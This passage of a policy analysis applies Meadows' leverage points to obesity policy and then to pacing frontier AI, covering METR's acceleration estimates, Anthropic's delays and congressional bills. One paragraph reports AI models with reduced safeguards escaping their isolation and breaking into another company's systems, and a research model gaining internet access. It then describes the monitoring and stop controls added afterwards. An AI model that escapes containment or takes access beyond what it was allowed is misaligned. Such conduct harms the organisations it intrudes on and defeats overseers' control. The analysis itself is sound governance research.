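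The coder's judgement matters as much here as in public health. Suppose a law requires banks to tell people when software has rejected their loan application, and why. One coder might call this a rule and another an information flow, as with the 1986 law that made American factories report their pollution. Both answers fall in the pathway zone, so the two coders would agree if they used four zones instead of twelve levels. A third coder might notice that rejected applicants will complain and the bank will correct its software, which is a balancing loop and belongs in the process zone.

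If 8 of a country's 20 AI policies were disclosure laws of this kind and the other 12 were technical standards, the first two coders would put 40% of the policies in the pathway zone and the third would put none there. All three codings are reasonable, but the third coder also has to predict what applicants and banks will do, so that coder's answer depends partly on whether the law works.

### Does policy fail because it is shallow?

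Many writers infer from these counts that policies disappoint because they act on shallow leverage points. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, reports a more cautious version of this claim from the literature, that efforts may stall if people ignore goals, beliefs and paradigms.

The counts alone can't show that shallow policies fail more often. If 76% of failed obesity policies and 76% of successful ones were shallow, depth would be unrelated to failure. Researchers would need to know which policies succeeded, and coding studies rarely record this. Johnston and colleagues coded recommendations, some of which governments may never have carried out.

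A small share of actions at the level of intent may also be normal, because an institution has a few main goals and thousands of budgets, targets and standards. If a health service adopted a new goal and then changed 19 budgets and targets to match, a coder would put 5% of its actions at the level of intent. That is the same share as in the food and energy research, even though the new goal led to all the other changes.

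Dorninger and colleagues compared the leverage level of interventions with their outcomes. Lower emissions, more efficient technology and new income were linked largely to changes in parameters. More collaboration and equality were linked mostly to changes in design, and over half of the interventions behind a shift in norms targeted intent. The result for emissions seems to count against the claim that shallow changes achieve little, since lowering emissions is a major aim of sustainability policy. But the outcomes were those that each paper proposed or observed, so some were only hoped for. The pattern also partly reflects what people set out to do, because those who want to change norms will naturally work on norms.

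Dorninger and colleagues call research on parameters indispensable, and add that a change in values doesn't always lead to a better environment. But they argue that goals and design limit how far anyone can change the parameters. For example, a government committed to cheap petrol will probably not raise fuel tax by much. Researchers could test this argument by checking whether governments that changed their goals later made larger changes to taxes and standards than similar governments that hadn't.

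Breslin and colleagues report related evidence from community obesity programmes. An earlier review had scored programmes on ten features of a whole-systems approach, such as leadership across the system, community engagement and monitoring. A programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had only four of the features, yet children's fitness and BMI improved. Others that reported benefits had seven, eight or nine. So a programme didn't need more than four features to succeed. However, these features aren't leverage points, and the Cambridge study followed children over time without randomising them.

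Outcomes can be as hard to code as actions. One review recorded a harmful effect for Be Active Eat Well, an Australian programme, because children's BMI scores had risen. Another review recorded a benefit, apparently because the scores had risen less than in the comparison group.

Defenders of sorting can reply that it is meant to widen the range of options, not to explain failure. Bolton and colleagues suggest that planners use their framework to find levels where they have planned no action. Nabavi and Browne offer questions for each zone, such as who makes the rules and who will lose from a system. As with the veterans' diagram, these prompts can help even if Meadows' ranking is wrong.

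A plan doesn't necessarily need actions at every level, though. A town with good drinking water but no fountains may need only fountains. And if planners are judged by how many levels they cover, they can fill the upper ones with statements of intent. Some English councils' plans already contain statements that could be used this way. A council that lists "make healthy weight a priority for all" as a change of paradigm should have to name something it will stop doing as a result.

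## Applying the ideas to the governance of AI

Sorting AI policies by level, as the four zones for responsible AI do, doesn't show how the policies would affect one another or how companies would react to them. Some researchers therefore want governments to treat AI as a complex system, one whose parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. They contrast this with risk regulation, in which a government sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones, as the European Union's AI Act does.

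### Proposals to treat AI as a complex system

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) recommends that regulators act early and on a large scale, change their rules as they learn more, and accept incomplete evidence when a harm could spread quickly. One of its examples is a flaw in an automated trading tool that many firms use. By the time a regulator fully understood the flaw, the losses might already have spread through the market.

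Kolt and colleagues draw their support for this advice from other fields, chiefly pandemics, where closing a border works much better before a virus has spread than after. They don't report a case in which AI rules designed this way did better than conventional ones, and most AI rules are too new to provide one.

Critics of precaution say that it gives up too many of the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues answer that delay can multiply the damage from a spreading harm, while the costs of early safeguards often grow at a steady rate. Suppose safeguards cost 1 a month and would prevent a failure whose damage starts at 1 and doubles every month. After six months the safeguards have cost 6 and the damage would have reached 64, so the safeguards are worth having if the chance of failure is above about 9%. After ten months the figures are 10 and 1,024, and a chance of 1% is enough.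 The argument is strong for harms that spread this way, but a regulator with little evidence may not know whether a particular harm would double every month or stay small.

A defender of risk regulation could add that it already adapts. According to Kolt and colleagues' own table, the EU can amend key parts of the AI Act without rewriting the whole law, and the American standards institute calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document". The table also shows a danger of flexible rules, because an American president could easily change the 2023 executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

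Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, calls risk-based approaches "structurally incapable" of managing harms that arise from many interacting parts. Citing Meadows, Paz wants regulators to map the actors, incentives and feedback loops around an AI system and look for leverage points. Paz then wants regulators to simulate a rule before adopting it and treat it as provisional afterwards.

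Paz's main example is a hypothetical regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk software, such as hiring tools. Firms respond by splitting each decision between several programs and a person, so that no single program counts as high-risk. The software passes every audit, but the combined process still discriminates, and small firms that can't afford such arrangements leave the market. This is a believable case of rule beating. Paz says that people have repeatedly observed this pattern, but names no real case.

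A defender of risk-based rules could accept the whole story and conclude that the regulator should have audited the hiring decision instead of each program. That would be a better risk rule, and writing it wouldn't require a new theory. Fixed categories also let a company find out in advance what it has to do, and let a court decide whether the company did it. If every rule is provisional, companies may wait for the next version instead of complying. Paz concedes that risk-based rules are useful in limited contexts, so the disagreement is largely about how limited those contexts are.

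*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) draws five principles for AI governance from CAPIRE, a framework for studying why engineering students drop out. The principles are that analysts should use only information that was available at the time, map structures instead of assigning risk labels, expect different types of people to respond differently, separate causes from correlations, and simulate policies before trying them. An example of such a structure is a rigid curriculum, where failing one course can block several others, so a small setback can grow until the student leaves.

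Paz argues that universities and AI markets are formally alike, not just metaphorically. Meadows could say this about a population and an economy because the same equation described both. Paz's comparison is a table of matching descriptions, such as students and firms both adapting to rules. Two systems that fit the same description can still behave differently. For instance, students rarely help to write their university's exam rules, whereas AI companies lobby the governments that regulate them. Paz admits that AI governance largely lacks the kind of data that universities have, so the advice remains untested where Paz wants to apply it.

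### Four loops in the effort to slow AI down

This section tries the method on a current problem, the effort to slow frontier AI (the most capable models). The diagram and the placements on Meadows' list below are this report's analysis, and nobody has tested them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. The head of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had disagreed two days earlier.

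One of the diagram's two main stocks is the capability of the best models. The other is safeguards, which include security, monitoring and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend).

| Loop | Causes and signs | Minus signs | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | capability →(+) research done by AI →(+) rate of improvement →(+) capability | 0 | Reinforcing |
| Rivalry | A's capability →(+) B's shortfall →(+) B's effort →(+) B's capability →(+) A's shortfall →(+) A's effort →(+) A's capability | 0 | Reinforcing |
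| Slowing down | capability →(+) gap above safeguards →(+) concern →(+) pauses and rules →(−) rate of improvement →(+) capability | 1 | Balancing |
| Catching up | gap above safeguards →(+) concern →(+) safety work →(+) safeguards →(−) gap above safeguards | 1 | Balancing |

The best evidence for the AI research loop comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement behind this estimate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, progress was 1.9 times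 as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. So the information outsiders need to judge the AI research loop might also strengthen the loop at other developers.

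A doubled pace shows that AI is speeding up research, but not that the effect will keep growing, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The evidence for rivalry is mostly testimony. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. OpenAI says that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

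OpenAI's conduct is better evidence for the slowing-down loop. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cybersecurity test in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and early signs that an upcoming model might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

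### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

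The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Three days is about 7% of six weeks, so in the model Anthropic makes up about 93% or more of the lost time. It can do this because its other research continues, and pretraining can use any better methods found before it starts in January. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused methods an "algorithmic overhang".

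But the estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the slowing-down loop, and Anthropic's stated aims concern the catching-up loop. If six weeks is long enough to fix a serious security weakness, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The new weights also won't exist during the weeks when they would have been easiest to steal. How much the delay helps depends on what Anthropic's security and alignment teams achieve by January, which the estimate leaves out.

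A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. That makes a sham less likely, but outsiders would need to see how the company used its computers to be sure.

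### Why a repeated wait does more

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit on how much of a company's computing power can go to research on capabilities. The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for all of these measures. The estimates refer to different milestones, so only large differences between rows mean much.

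| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
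| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | 1 year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during the waits with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", about three to six times as long as 126 days.

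A small model shows why a 60-day wait can cost more than 60 days. Suppose capability x grows at a speed proportional to the capability of the model that researchers are using. If they have to wait a time T before using each new model, then:

rate of change of x at time t = k × x(t − T)

This is the car dealer's equation without the minus sign. If x grows at a steady rate g, then g = k × e^(−gT). If capability would double every 12 months without a wait, a 60-day wait increases the doubling time to 13.3 months, or by 11%. If it would double every 2 months, the same wait increases the doubling time to 3.1 months, or by 55%.

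The wait therefore slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one, which supports Amodei's description of it as a "control rod". It recurs with every new AI model, so the lost time adds up. Postponing one training run, by contrast, changes neither k nor T, so growth then continues at its old rate. But the small mathematical model exaggerates the effect of a wait because it leaves out human researchers, who can keep working with whichever AI model they have.

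In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

### Placing the measures on Meadows' list

| Measure | Placement | Alternative |
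| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Numbers (12) | Rules (5), if every later model has to meet the same standard |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Delays (9) | Rules (5), if a law requires it |
| OpenAI's September pause | Numbers (12) | Balancing loops (8), for the controls it introduced afterwards |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Information flows (6) | Rules (5), if someone outside the company can stop training |
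| Bills before Congress | Rules (5) | Reinforcing loops (7), for limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Anthropic's six-week delay moves a single date, so it isn't a delay in Meadows's sense, which is a lag that affects a feedback loop on every cycle. Amodei's explanation suggests something more lasting, because he says Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. If Anthropic holds later generations to such a standard too, that would be a rule, though one the company could drop.

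OpenAI's September pause also only moved dates, by 11 days. The controls it now has in place matter more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The faster response strengthens a balancing loop, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI has also dealt with that delay for one kind of problem. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

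A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". As long as OpenAI writes and judges these documents itself, they mainly improve information within the company. The requirement would become a rule in Meadows' stronger sense if an independent auditor could halt the run.

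In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that even this would work. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would continue dangerously, but with the auditors' approval. This would be rule beating at a point fairly high on Meadows' list of leverage points.

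Simpler limits have the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

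Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

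These are mostly rules, and they would also give someone outside the companies control over the rules, which Meadows considered very important. But a rule can rank high on her list and still miss the right loop. The AI research loop runs on models that a company uses internally, so requiring approval before release would, on its own, barely affect it, just as the car dealer's attempt to notice sales sooner did nothing about the loop that was causing her swings. A limit on capability growth ranks lower, but it would act directly on the AI research loop.

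The cap on computing power is an even clearer exception to the ranking, because it's a number but has the largest estimated effect in the table of delays. Meadows allowed for such exceptions when a number sets the strength of a reinforcing loop, as the cap does. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think that a cap would slow progress immediately, that a wait would have longer-term, structural benefits, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed it.

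### Eighteen months at 14 points a year

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the score would rise about 21 points during an 18-month delay, three-quarters of its rise over those two years. At twice that pace, it would rise about 42 points, one and a half times the two-year rise.

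The figure of 42 is probably too high for the whole industry. METR's doubling applies only to Anthropic, and the 14-point average already includes some months after Anthropic sped up. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the law would arrive about 29 points later. Even so, a law that names specific dangers or test scores could be out of date when it takes effect.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Starting the law after nine months instead of 18, or halving the pace of AI, would cut the 42 points to 21. Congress could also write rules that adjust automatically, as President Carter's proposed petrol tax would have. A waiting period for any model significantly more capable than the last would stay relevant as scores rose, unlike a rule based on a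 fixed score.

People who monitor AI for danger can also be late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it nearly four months later.

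### What the loops add, and other ways to draw them

Much of this analysis could be done without Meadows. Policy analysts already know that companies race and that laws arrive late, and the AI Futures Project made its estimates without her list of leverage points. Drawing the loops was useful mainly because it distinguished slowing down from catching up. Someone who looked only at the 2 to 3 days could dismiss Anthropic's delay without asking what the company did with the time.

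Meadows's list was most useful for showing that none of these measures changes a goal. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree about what pacing is for, so choosing between 14 and 60 days won't settle the argument.

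Another analyst might doubt the rivalry loop. As with the two hospitals buying scanners, it matters whether each company wants to be ahead of the others or just wants the best model it can build. Companies may relax when Anthropic slows down if they compare themselves with it, but otherwise they will carry on as before. A company that sees a chance to overtake may even speed up. Pausing may also cost less than the loop implies. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

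Including China could also change the diagram. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. An analyst who includes this effect will worry less about the United States slowing down alone.

Amodei's essay suggests two more arrows, both leading to safeguards. He expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI. If he is right, slowing capability could also slow the safeguards. He also says that rival companies take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. Rivalry would then improve safety as well as capability, but the evidence for this is his own account.

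### Observations that would count against the diagram

Anthropic could test the AI research loop during its own experiment. At the end of each 14-day wait, it could give the new model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and to the others two weeks later. If the teams with the new model progressed no faster than the others, the effect of capability on research would be much weaker than METR's estimate implies, and waiting periods would probably achieve little.

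To test the rivalry loop, researchers could check whether other companies changed how much computing power they devoted to capabilities after Anthropic's delay. Larsen and Dean's proposal would make this possible by requiring companies to disclose how they use their computers and let an independent auditor check the figures. One delay wouldn't be enough evidence, since companies change their plans for many reasons. But if rivals didn't respond to several delays, the claim that the loop exists would be hard to defend.

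The slowing-down loop should produce more pauses or stricter rules as incidents become more serious. If incidents became more frequent and companies stopped pausing, OpenAI's two pauses would look like exceptions.

The first test of the catching-up loop comes in January. Independent evaluators already work inside Anthropic and could compare its security and alignment before and after the delay. If training starts on time with the same weaknesses, the loop has failed in this case. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei says Anthropic would postpone training again if necessary. If Anthropic postponed training when the safeguards weren't ready, even as its rivals kept going, that would be better evidence of its goals than either of his essays.
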